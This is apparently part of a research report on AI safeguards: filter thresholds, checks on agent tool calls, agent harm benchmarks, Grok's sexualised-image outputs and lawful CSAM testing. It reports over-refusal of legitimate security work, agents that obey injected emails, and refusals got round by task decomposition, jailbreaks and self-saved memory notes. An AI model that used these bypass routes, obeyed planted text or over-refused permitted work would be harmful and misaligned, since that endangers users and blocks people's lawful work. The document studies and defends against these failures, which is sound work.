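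The second filter examines only about one request in 1,000, so the company can use a slow and expensive one, which is why several of the systems above use two stages. In the Gemini study, Kramár and colleagues let the probe decide the clear cases and sent the rest to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than the language model alone and cost about a fiftieth as much, though the margins of error were wide.

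On real traffic, Anthropic's probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system refused 0.05% of requests. At those rates, 10 million requests would lead to about 550,000 second-stage checks and 5,000 refusals. If 100 of the requests were violations, at least 4,900 of the refusals would be mistakes.

Test results can hide this problem. About 45% of the sessions in Alfano and colleagues' test contained something harmful, so most alarms were true. If the same probe's false-alarm rate of 0.56% at the 5% setting held, it would raise about 56,000 false alarms on 10 million harmless coding sessions.

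False alarms also add up over a long session. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of passages, and an agent reads and writes 200 passages during a job. If the errors were independent, the filter would interrupt 18% of lawful jobs. Because one false alarm can stop a whole session, Alfano and colleagues set their limits by the share of sessions that the probe flags.

### Errors that filters share

The calculation above assumes that the second filter clears 99% of the first one's false alarms. It may do much worse, because many of those 10,000 requests will be hard cases, such as a novelist's chapter about abuse or a tester's question about an attack, and the second filter may misclassify them for the same reasons the first did. If it cleared only 80% of them, about 2,000 false alarms would remain and only 4% of the final alarms would be true.

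Filters can also miss the same violations. Suppose a company runs two filters on everything and blocks whatever either one flags. If each misses 5% of violations and their errors are independent, both will miss only one violation in 400. But if both miss the same 5%, one violation in 20 still gets through, and the second filter adds nothing.

Shared training is one reason for this. If staff mistakenly label a type of scam as harmless, every classifier trained on those labels may repeat the error. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe partly on scores from another classifier, so the probe could have learned some of that classifier's errors.

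Even so, the probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. This is probably because the probe uses the model's activations, while the classifiers use only the text. Companies may therefore gain more from adding a different kind of filter than from adding another of the same kind. Kramár and colleagues' results also suggest this, since the probe and the language model had different weaknesses.

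### Choosing the threshold

A company should block at a lower score when missing a violation would do more harm. Let p be the probability that a request is a violation, M the harm of missing a violation and F the harm of blocking a lawful request. Blocking does less harm on average than allowing the request when p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p > F ÷ (F + M).

If a missed violation is 99 times as harmful as a wrongful block, the company should block whenever the probability of a violation is above 1%. If the two are equally harmful, it should block only when the probability is above 50%. A picture that might be CSAM is close to the first case, because the victim can suffer for years while an innocent user loses one picture. A clumsy email that might be a scam is closer to the second, especially if another filter will check it before it goes out.

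A classifier's score is often not the true probability of a violation. If half of the test examples are harmful, a score of 50% may mean that the filter found no evidence either way. In traffic where one request in 100,000 is a violation, the same score would mean a probability of about one in 100,000. A company therefore has to adjust its thresholds to its own traffic.

When Kramár and colleagues at Google chose a threshold, they gave a weight of 50 to the rate of false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 to the rate of missed attacks and 2 to the rate of false alarms on harmless security questions. These weights protect the great majority of users, who never ask about hacking, but shift the burden of false alarms onto people who defend computer systems.

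Anthropic made a similar choice for its Claude Fable 5 model. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four classes:

- **Prohibited uses**, such as developing malware or sending phishing messages that deliver it. The classifiers should block all of these.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as penetration testing and writing exploits. Anthropic expects to block these too, until it has better ways to limit them to trustworthy users.
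- **Low-risk dual use**, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but blocks a large fraction as a "safety margin".
- **Benign use**, such as fixing known flaws and training staff in security. Any blocks here are likely to be false alarms.

Anthropic can adjust the safety margin, and it made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The bank's tester could probably get help repairing the flaw and might get help detecting it, but should expect a refusal for a program that exploits it. The bank's permission would not change that, even though Anthropic's usage policy allows authorised work.

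These classifiers do not cover scams that have no malware or other connection to hacking, though separate classifiers cover some of the subjects they leave out. A fake login page is hard to place because it contains no malware, yet Anthropic lists credential theft under high-risk dual use. A criminal's page and one made for a freight company's training exercise could therefore both trigger the filter.

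The right threshold also depends on what action follows a flag. A company might automatically withhold a picture if there is a 1% chance that it shows a child, but closing the user's account or reporting the user needs much stronger evidence. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* warns that a false CSAM flag can have devastating consequences, because people often depend on a few accounts for many services.

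## What changes when the system acts as well as answers?

Once an AI system can act, a filter on its replies covers only a small part of what it does. An agent can save a page to a file that nobody opens, email hundreds of people, then report that the job is done. A harmful job may consist of steps that each look ordinary, and text on a web page can redirect an agent to do harm even if its user asked for nothing wrong. Companies therefore have to check tool calls as well, especially those that send or publish something.

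### What a reply filter misses

A chatbot only produces replies, so a filter that blocks a harmful reply prevents the harm. An agent often replies after it has already acted, and the reply may not show whether the action was harmful. For example, an agent could write "The page is online and I have emailed the list" after setting up either a training exercise or a fraud.

In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) reviewed 40 tests of agent safety. They point out that a service can filter a harmful sentence, but nobody can "unfilter" an email that an agent has already sent. Lawful content can also do harm if an agent sends it to the wrong recipient. Giving a tool wrong details like this is the most common tool error they describe.

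Checking each step separately also loses information. Suppose, hypothetically, that one job in 1,000 is a fraud, and that a particular job has five features, each twice as common in frauds as in honest work. A filter that checks only one feature should put the chance of fraud at about 0.2%. If the features are independent, a filter that checks all five doubles the odds five times, from 1 to 999 to 32 to 999, or a chance of about 3%. A company that investigates anything above 1% would investigate this job only if it checked the features together.

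*SafeArena* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025) reports an early experiment with 49 harmful tasks that a web agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had refused. When a person gave the agent each task again as a series of small steps, it completed all 49, after an average of 1.26 attempts each.

### One job, checked step by step

In the earlier example, the freight company wants to train its staff and the stranger wants their passwords, but both tell their agents to copy the company's login page, write a message and send it to 400 employees.

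| Step | What a check can see | What could separate the exercise from the fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Request and plan | All three parts of the job, and the reason the user gives | Who owns the account; the stated reason proves little |
| Copying the page | The code, including what the page does with anything people type | An exercise only has to record who typed a password, not the password itself |
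| Putting the page online | The web address and the account behind it | Proof that the customer controls the domain of the page it is copying |
| Writing the message | The text, the link and the sender's name | Very little, since a good exercise uses the same words as a fraud |
| Sending | The recipients, the sending account and the number of messages | Approval from the company through a channel the user does not control |

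A filter that checks only the message would examine the least informative step. The recipients are less helpful than they first appear, because the same 400 people are on both lists. The agent can still use them to detect a false explanation. If the user says the job is a staff exercise but the list includes customers, the agent should stop.

An agent that emails a mailing list may have to check who is on it. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends a presentation to an internal mailing group, as its user asked. One member of the group has an outside address. The agent's log shows a routine internal email, and only the group's membership list reveals the leak.

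Authorisation is the best evidence if it comes from outside the chat. Setia and colleagues had an AI judge read the logs of harmful jobs. The judge recognised the harm in one of six runs when the agent's instructions included a claim that the work was authorised, and in four of six when they did not. A judge that inspected the affected computer instead found the harm every time. Six runs are too few to establish the effect. Campbell and colleagues found that claims of authorisation made models refuse legitimate security work more often, so such claims may cause models both to miss harm and to refuse legitimate work.

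Proof of domain control would not stop the stranger if they had taken over an employee's account with access to the company's website. For a message to all staff, the company could require a second employee to approve the exercise in the company's own system.

### Where the checks belong

A check on the plan happens before the agent acts, and it may be the only time the whole job can be seen in one place. The model can do part of this check itself. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the model tends to raise concerns earlier than its predecessors, for instance by asking what a requested item is for before starting work.

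Checking an agent's plan still misses some unsafe plans. Li and colleagues describe SafeToolBench, which uses 1,200 adversarial instructions to assess an agent's planned tool use before the agent acts. The method proposed alongside it caught 83% of the unsafe plans and missed about one in six. A plan can also change once the agent reads a web page or the user adds another request.

The next check belongs between writing code and running it. For the bank's security tester, the check can compare the address the program will contact with a list of systems the bank has approved. The check can also read files the user never opens.

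The last check should come just before the agent sends or publishes something. The company can then compare the actual recipients, web address and text with what the user asked for. The agent can usually read pages and save drafts without pausing, because the company can still discard the results.

Checking only at a few decisive moments also limits false alarms. In the earlier example, a filter that checked 200 passages interrupted 18% of lawful jobs. Three checks with the same 0.1% error rate would interrupt 0.3%. The company could check the batch of 400 emails once, as long as the agent cannot change it afterwards.

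Some of these checks do not need an AI model. For example, a company can set its email tool to reject any address outside its own domain. Many deployers instead write such rules into the model's instructions and rely on the model to follow them. *ASTRA* (Hazan, Mathov and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open models this way, using ten simulated agents and 140 attempts to make them break their rules or misuse their tools. How well a model kept to the rules did not correlate with how well it resisted generally harmful requests. A deployer therefore cannot assume that a model that refuses to help someone build a bomb will also keep email inside the company.

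Each company has only part of the evidence. The model's provider sees the text, the software firm that sells the agent sees the tool calls, and the freight company knows who is allowed to run an exercise. The software firm is probably best placed to hold the emails until the freight company approves them.

A further check after the agent finishes can find harm that the earlier checks missed. Setia and colleagues compared a judge that read the agent's log with one that inspected the files, accounts and websites the agent had used. In 127 cases of actual harm, the first judge caught 60%, the second caught 78%, and the two together caught 86%. A single judge with access to both sources did worse than the second judge alone, apparently because it gathered less evidence once it had the log.

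The inspector also raised more false alarms than the log reader, flagging 14 of 86 harmless cases compared with 6. With one model, it cost about 50 cents per case. Setia and colleagues suggest running the inspector once over a large set of tasks and turning what it finds into cheap fixed rules, rather than using it as a live monitor.

### When text redirects the agent

An agent reads web pages, emails and documents to do its work, and any of them may contain instructions from someone other than the user. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. For example, a user may ask only for a summary of their inbox, but one of the emails may contain instructions for the agent to forward a private file.

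Older agents often followed such instructions. In InjecAgent, a test with 1,054 cases that Li and colleagues describe, an agent built on GPT-4 did so 24% of the time, and 47% when the attacks were stronger. In WASP, which uses realistic websites, attacks succeeded at least partly in up to 86% of cases. WASP describes the agents' defence as "security by incompetence" because the agents often started the attacker's task but could not finish it.

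An email can mislead an agent through ordinary persuasion, without a hidden command. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested this on six inbox-managing agents built on recent models. The agents caught every phishing email taken from public collections and complied with none. Four of the six did much worse when the researchers used new emails adapted to each agent's behaviour. On a combined scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe), the agent built on Qwen3.7-Plus scored 0.95 on the adapted emails, compared with 0.12 on unadapted synthetic ones. Agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash stayed comparatively stable.

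In a test of nine other agents, four detected fewer than 10% of the phishing emails and complied with more than 45% of the requests. An agent that drafted a cautious reply instead of reporting or ignoring the email also counted as missing it, so not every missed detection was dangerous. The test scored the actions agents chose and the replies they drafted, but no agent sent anything. A check before sending could have stopped some of these replies.

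Newer models seem to resist redirection better. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on an outside test by the security company Gray Swan. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the models that followed, notes a further improvement. The other checks are still needed, since an attacker can try many messages and needs only one to work.

A check is most useful when it compares the tool call with the user's original request. A request to summarise an inbox gives the agent no reason to send anyone a password. This comparison works even when a filter fails to recognise a phishing email, but it is weaker if the user has given the agent a broad job such as "deal with my email".

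An agent's own notes can also change what it does. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B save lessons from its past tasks. Its refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, although nobody had retrained the model or planted anything in its memory. Li and colleagues warn that when a long job fills the model's working memory, software may shorten the record and drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting". A company that tests an agent only when it is first deployed would miss both problems.

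### Refusing a task and failing at it

An agent may leave a harmful task unfinished because it refused or because it lacked the ability to complete it. Only refusal is a safeguard, since a more capable model may later complete the same task. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of the first tests to distinguish refusal from inability.

AgentHarm has 110 basic tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Variations in wording and detail bring the total to 440. Each task requires two to eight simulated tools, such as a search engine or an email account. Each task also has a human-written scoring guide that checks, for example, whether the agent used the right tools in the right order. An AI model judges only narrow questions, such as whether an email is about the right subject. Each harmful task also has a harmless version, which shows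 how skilled the agent is when it has no reason to refuse.

The overall harm score is roughly the share of tasks the agent did not refuse, multiplied by its score on those tasks. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that is 14.8% × 91.0%, or 13.5%.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Score on the tasks it did not refuse | Overall harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 75.5% | 29.3% | 7.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 91.0% | 13.5% |
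| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 90.1% | 48.4% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% | 83.0% | 82.2% |

Gemini 1.0 Pro had the lowest harm score of these four, although it refused fewer tasks than Claude. It did so badly on the tasks it attempted that its lack of skill could be mistaken for safety. Refusals were also easy to weaken. A standard jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training) raised Claude's harm score from 13.5% to 68.7% without making the agent noticeably less competent.

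Andriushchenko and colleagues also rewrote 76 of the tasks so that a chatbot could answer them without tools. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of these, compared with 50.0% of the agent tasks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 95.5%, compared with 88.6%. Although the requests were not identical, the results suggest that developers had trained the models to refuse mainly in conversations.

SafeArena moved the test to working copies of four kinds of website, including a forum and an online shop. Tur and colleagues wrote 250 harmful tasks and paired each with a similar safe one. They also recorded how each attempt ended. Human reviewers found these results on the 150 harmful tasks that people had designed:

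| Outcome | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen-2-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused at once | 18.8% | 0.0% |
| Started, then refused | 45.1% | 0.7% |
| Tried and failed | 29.9% | 77.1% |
| Completed | 6.2% | 22.2% |

Late refusals matter more for agents than for chatbots, because an agent that refuses to send a fraudulent email may already have put the fake page online. Claude's refusal rate of about 64% includes many cases where it had already done part of the work.

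The SafeArena paper reports two rates at which GPT-4o completed harmful tasks, 34.7% and 22.8%. The higher rate probably comes from an AI judge's assessment of the 150 human-designed tasks, and the lower one from an automatic check of all 250.

To adjust for skill, Tur and colleagues took the pairs in which an agent completed the safe task and calculated how often it did not complete the harmful one. Claude scored 55.0% and Qwen 21.5%. The adjustment is imperfect. Llama-3.2-90B scored slightly higher than GPT-4o (34.0% versus 31.7%), even though it refused far fewer harmful tasks (11.4% versus 31.4%). Llama struggled with web tasks of every kind, so it probably failed at some harmful ones because it lacked the skill.

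OS-Harm, from the same year, covers agents that operate a whole computer. Its 150 tasks include deliberate misuse, prompt injection and harmful mistakes by the model, and people labelled the agents' behaviour from the logs. When Setia and colleagues used these cases, the log reader caught 67% of the harms and the inspector caught 64%. The inspector lost the advantage it had in the other tests because in some OS-Harm cases the harm is obeying an instruction, which leaves no trace on the computer.

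### Longer conversations and newer models

Most of these tests measure how the agent responds to a single harmful instruction. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) introduces STING, a system that spreads each harmful goal over a conversation. AI models play the user, respond to refusals and judge whether the agent has completed each part of the goal. The researchers used 44 AgentHarm scenarios in four versions each, for a total of 176 prompts, and kept AgentHarm's scoring.

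| Model | Harm score, single request | Harm score, conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0% | 32.3% |

The comparison favours the conversations, because STING could try up to ten plans for each prompt and only the best score counted. But extra attempts do not explain the whole result, since another method, designed for chatbots, had up to five attempts and scored lower than the single requests.

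Talokar and colleagues then added safeguards to the agent built on Qwen3-Next. A filter that checked each of the user's messages reduced the harm score by no more than 3.8% in any language. OpenAI's moderation tool, which checked both the user's messages and the agent's replies, reduced it by 10.0% on average. A safety instruction to the model reduced it by 37.3% but also lowered the score on harmless tasks by 5.8%. The filters' weak results are consistent with harmful tasks being split across messages, since each message may look harmless by itself.

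A safety instruction is easy to add, but it may not work as well in other settings. In SafePro, a test of agents doing professional work, Li and colleagues found that such instructions reduced unsafe behaviour by only 5–10%.

STING also tested three of the models in six non-English languages. Earlier research on chatbots had found weaker safeguards in languages with less training data, but these agents showed no consistent pattern. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to misuse in French, Ukrainian and Urdu than in English, while Qwen3-Next was harder to misuse in Hindi and Telugu. The researchers attribute much of Qwen's resistance to clumsy tool use in those languages, so this resistance may again reflect a lack of skill.

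All five models date from late 2025. For newer models, developers have published more comparisons than scores. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more legitimate ones. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 responded badly to single harmful requests slightly more often than other recent Claude models, and did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. Safety instructions improved its results in both kinds of test.

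AI agents' lack of skill no longer offers much protection against harm. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests whether coding agents cause harm while doing what the user asked, and scores the harm separately from task completion. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5-Pro and GPT-5.6-Sol completed more than 95% of the tasks on average but still caused some of the harms, which a completion score alone would not have shown.

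### Do simulated tasks say anything about real misuse?

A sceptic can point out that AgentHarm's email tool only returns a prepared answer, and that Andriushchenko and colleagues call their own tasks proxies for harm. The requests in these tests are also unusually frank. Tur and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of SafeArena's tasks reveals their harmful purpose, whereas a real attacker might claim to be training staff. Li and colleagues report that in tests where an AI model simulates the tools, almost a third of the apparent failures may not be realistic.

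These are good reasons not to read a harm score of 48% as a forecast that half of attempted frauds will succeed. But the tests do show whether an agent will attempt fraud. Unless the model recognises the test, calling a fake email tool is evidence that it would call a real one.

Simulation may make agents look safer than they are. Li and colleagues found consistently higher rates of unsafe behaviour in more realistic tests than in simpler tests of similar risks. Only five of the 40 tests they reviewed ran agents on live systems or with real tools in isolated containers. The realistic tests may also differ in other ways, such as giving agents more freedom, so realism might not fully explain the higher rates.

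Using the scores to rank models is harder to defend. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four tests, and agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some disagreement was likely because the tests covered different risks, but a company that chose its model from one ranking could have chosen a different model using another. Also, 24 of the 40 tests measure only safety, so an agent that refused every request could do very well on them. The results are more useful for comparing one agent with and without a particular safeguard on the same tasks, as Talokar and colleagues did.

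Several of these tests leave out child safety. It is not among AgentHarm's 11 categories or SafeArena's five, and STING reuses AgentHarm's scenarios. A likely reason is that researchers prepare the material an agent will handle in a test and keep what it produces, and either could be a crime with CSAM. Scores in other categories are a poor substitute, because Andriushchenko and colleagues found that refusals and harm scores varied with the type of harm.

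## How well do child-safety safeguards hold, and how can they be tested lawfully?

Nobody can say how often most AI systems produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM), because a tester who gets a system to make it may commit the offence the safeguards are meant to prevent. The best public evidence comes from the failure of the chatbot Grok, which posted millions of sexualised images on the social network X in the winter of 2025 to 2026. Researchers estimated from a sample that about 23,000 of them showed children. Britain and the EU have begun to change their laws to allow some testing, but neither gives testers a general right to do it.

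### What Grok's image feature allowed

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXSI, which also owned X at the time. On 29 December 2025, according to The Independent, X offered users a feature for altering photographs of real people. Users could ask Grok to remove someone's clothes or put the person in a bikini. Grok posted the result publicly from its own X account, so a single request both generated and distributed the picture.

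Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok over the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, estimated how many were sexual:

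1. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok had produced since 29 December.
2. It classified the sample with the help of AI. An image counted as sexualised if, for example, it showed someone in a sexual position or in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear.
3. It found 12,995 sexualised images, or 65%. Of these, 101 appeared to show children.
4. It scaled those numbers up to the full 4.6 million. The result was about 3 million sexualised images, including 23,338 of children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

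The estimate is based on only 101 images of children, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. The definition of "sexualised" matters more, because it included pictures of children in swimsuits, which would often not meet the legal definition of CSAM. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports the estimate as "at least 23,000" CSAM images, which the sample cannot support. The number of illegal images among Grok's public posts may have been much lower. The sample also left out all images that people made privately.

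Other researchers confirmed the scale, though not the figure for children. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to analyse 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. In AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), 2% of some 20,000 images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, based on age estimates by Google's Gemini model. That 2% includes non-sexual images, so it does not contradict the other group's 0.5%.

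### What the company said and changed

Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, reported that by 3 January the Grok account had posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". The post came from the chatbot's own account, so it may not have been a considered admission by the company. An X spokesperson put the responsibility on users. TechSpot quoted the spokesperson as saying that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content".

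On 8 January, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. On 14 January, it stopped the account from editing real people into revealing clothing for all users, including paying ones. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* adds that Grok would also block such pictures of real people wherever they were illegal.

Conger and colleagues found that, under the new limits, Grok's account ignored most requests for bikini pictures but still made pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual content in private. Indicator reported that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) had linked the app to sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

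Problems continued for months. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit material still on the platform. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. The article does not make clear who tested this or when. Neither report gives a rate, so they do not show whether the problem became rarer.

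### Product decisions and filter errors

Most of what Grok posted was not the result of a filter letting through pictures it was supposed to block. Nearly two-thirds of the sampled images were sexualised under the researchers' broad definition, and Musk had publicised the feature with a bikini picture of himself. X cut the volume within days by restricting who could use the feature and later stopped most bikini requests, but it could have imposed both limits at launch.

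The pictures of children are harder to classify. X professes "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, so it presumably did not want them. But its decision to allow sexualised edits of adults made such errors much more likely. Once a service allows those edits, a 15-year-old's protection depends on software recognising that she is a minor, which Creţu and colleagues found it does badly. Charging for the feature does not solve this problem, because subscribers can upload photographs of children too.

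Vergnolle argues that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built, in the name of speed, edginess, and market value". The public record supports the claim that guardrails were missing better than it supports the alleged motive. Internal documents reportedly show that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, but the team's size does not prove why guardrails were missing.

The episode is therefore poor evidence of how well a carefully designed filter works. But it shows that a company can apply different rules to its app and its social network, so a test of one may reveal little about the other.

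### Where the investigations and suits stand

Ofcom opened its investigation of X on 12 January. In February it confirmed that xAI was outside its jurisdiction and announced a "behavioural audit", in which its researchers would examine X and Grok on X using Ofcom's own accounts and devices (Digital Policy Alert (2026)). According to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law* (2026), the investigation concerns whether X assessed and reduced the risk of sexual deepfakes spreading on its network.

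The case was still open when Ofcom last updated it on 14 October. In its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom narrows the case to X's duties on illegal content, including CSAM and intimate images. It set aside the duties to protect children from pornography after X fixed a fault in its age checks that was not directly related to the Grok reports. Ofcom has made no findings yet. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe X broke the law, it will issue a provisional notice and let X respond before it decides.

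The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. It had not announced a decision when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, although the chatbot was part of the network. One report rated the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". If X was free to leave Grok out, a platform could avoid assessing its riskiest product by calling it a separate service.

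*When "Virtual" Abuse Has Real Victims* (Jankowicz, 2026) describes a complaint that a woman suing as Jane Doe filed against xAI in the United States in late August 2026. Doe survived childhood sexual abuse that her abuser filmed. She alleges that this material was included in Grok's training data and that Grok now generates new abuse images of her. Her lawyers say that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection identified such images. They also allege that xAI instructed Grok in writing that certain words for young people do not necessarily mean someone underage.

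Doe has yet to prove these claims, and in December Vergnolle still described the one about training data as an accusation. Evidence that Grok generated Doe's likeness would not by itself prove that xAI trained the model on images of her abuse, since a user can also supply a photograph. If the instructions were as her lawyers describe, they would be further evidence of a product decision, because someone at the company would have had to write them.

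In a British case about images of an adult, the Labour MP Jess Asato alleges that Grok generated sexualised images of her without her consent. She has asked the High Court to order permanent safeguards in Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026) describes the case as a test of how British privacy law applies to AI systems. Such an order would apply to the model's maker, which Ofcom's investigation cannot reach.

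### What the IWF's counts measure

The IWF found 4,512 AI-generated abuse images in 2025 and 6,310 in the first half of 2026, a 40% increase, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). That percentage compares a full year with six months. The monthly average nearly tripled, from 376 images to about 1,050.

InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026), relaying The Guardian, explains that these are still images that the IWF assessed and found to meet the legal definition of CSAM. The 3,443 AI videos that the IWF identified in 2025 are counted separately, as are reports from children. A service that lets children report sexual images of themselves had already received 420 reports in 2026 of pictures that they believed someone had faked or altered, compared with 397 in all of 2025.

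Confusing these units can produce strange comparisons. In November 2025, the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* put the IWF's total at 426 pieces of reported material between January and October, up from 199 a year earlier. The 426 figure is less than a tenth of the 2025 image count, probably because one report can lead to many images.

None of the counts gives the failure rate of a particular AI system. Calculating that requires knowing how many times people asked the system for forbidden material and how often it complied. If two image services each produced 100 illegal pictures and the IWF found them all, their counts would be the same. But if one had received 1,000 forbidden requests and the other a million, the first would have failed a thousand times as often.

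The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) often cannot tell which model made an AI-generated abuse image, and many may come from open-weight models that offenders have adapted and run without filters. Its totals also depend on where its analysts look. A rising count is good evidence that more of this material is circulating where the IWF can find it, which should worry governments, but it is weak evidence that large commercial services' filters are getting worse.

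### Why a successful test can be a crime

In most red-teaming, a tester makes many attempts, saves the failures and shows them to the engineers. A phishing tester can send the fake email to their own account and do no harm. But with CSAM, it can be a crime to produce the image, keep it or email it to a colleague.

Confirming a lower failure rate takes more attempts. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts with no failures. If the system actually fails once in 1,000, which the tester cannot know in advance, those attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one illegal image.

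The EU has made the problem more pressing, because a provider will probably need test results to show that its safeguards are "reasonable and adequate".

### The British testing defence

In November 2025, the British government announced that it would let "authorised testers" check AI models before release to see whether they can generate CSAM. The BBC reported that technology companies and child-safety charities could qualify, and that the change would also help developers check their safeguards against extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images.

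The Crime and Policing Act 2026 contains what the government calls the technology testing defence. According to the government's factsheet on the Act, a minister can allow chosen organisations to hold child sexual abuse image-generators if they have a suitable reason, such as testing what the models can do to prevent future crime.

No one is protected until a minister uses the power to grant permission. The factsheet, published in May, gives no start date for the defence and names no authorised organisation. A company should therefore not assume it is covered, even if its purpose is clearly one the government meant the defence to serve.

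The factsheet's summary covers only the possession of generators, which fits a charity that examines an adapted model seized from offenders. A laboratory's own general-purpose model is probably not a CSA image-generator, but any abuse image it produces during testing is illegal to make. The November announcement was clearly meant to include such laboratories, so the written permission would need to cover making the images as well as possessing the software.

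### Recital 13 and national law in the EU

The European Union says in recital 13 of its 2026 amendment to the AI Act that the ban on CSAM systems should not stop anyone from marketing or using a system where a "without right" defence applies under national law. The recital's examples include red-teaming and evaluation, if their purpose is to assess "the system's compliance with the prohibition". The phrase "without right" comes from the 2011 directive on child sexual abuse, which requires countries to punish certain acts only if they are committed without right.

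This helps a provider that fears a fine under the AI Act. It does not create a defence to a criminal charge, because it leaves such defences to national law.

The stated purpose is also narrow. It fits a provider that tests its own image service before launch well. An academic who compares ten models to find the best training method is not obviously assessing any one system's compliance, though a cautious one might design the study to assess compliance too.

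### The American position

American testers would have to rely on defences that Congress and the courts created for other people. The PROTECT Act's defence might help a tester whose images were wholly synthetic, but it does not apply to an obscenity charge under section 1466A. The *Anderegg* ruling concerns possessing images at home, whereas testers make them, usually at work.

The Justice Department's policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research covers charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, not charges under CSAM laws. Congress does not appear to have created a specific defence for people who test AI models for CSAM. A provider's permission doesn't protect them either, because a company cannot authorise a crime. Prosecutors may well not want to charge a careful laboratory, but its lawyers cannot guarantee that.

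### Lawful substitutes

Testers can avoid making illegal images by testing parts of the system, or by testing the whole system on harmless content, but each method leaves something untested.

| Method | What it measures | What it leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Sending requests with the image generator switched off | How often refusals and request filters stop a forbidden request | What the generator would have drawn, and whether a later filter would have caught it |
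| Testing separately for ordinary pictures of children and for adult nudity | Whether the model has learned both | How readily it combines them |
| Testing a harmless combination, such as a child wearing glasses | How easily the model combines things that its developer tried to keep apart | Whether the result carries over to sexual content |
| Asking the system to undress consenting adults | Whether it undresses real people | Whether it treats a child's photograph differently |
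| Running the output filter on lawful pictures | How well it recognises nudity and children separately | How well it recognises actual CSAM |
| Sampling images that users have posted | What a product publishes in ordinary use | Blocked requests and private images |

The first method is the most direct way to measure refusals, but it suits providers better than outsiders because only someone who controls the system can switch off its image generator. A tester can apply the same idea to a text model by stopping each answer after a few words, which usually shows whether the model has refused. This would miss cases where the model starts to comply and then declines, or the reverse.

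Testing a model on each concept separately is most informative when the model fails. If it cannot draw a realistic naked body, it will have great difficulty making photorealistic CSAM unless somebody retrains it. If it can draw both naked adults and clothed children, the test shows only that it might be able to combine them. The glasses test that Creţu and colleagues used measures how well a model combines concepts, but they tested only the model, without the request and output filters that a commercial service would add.

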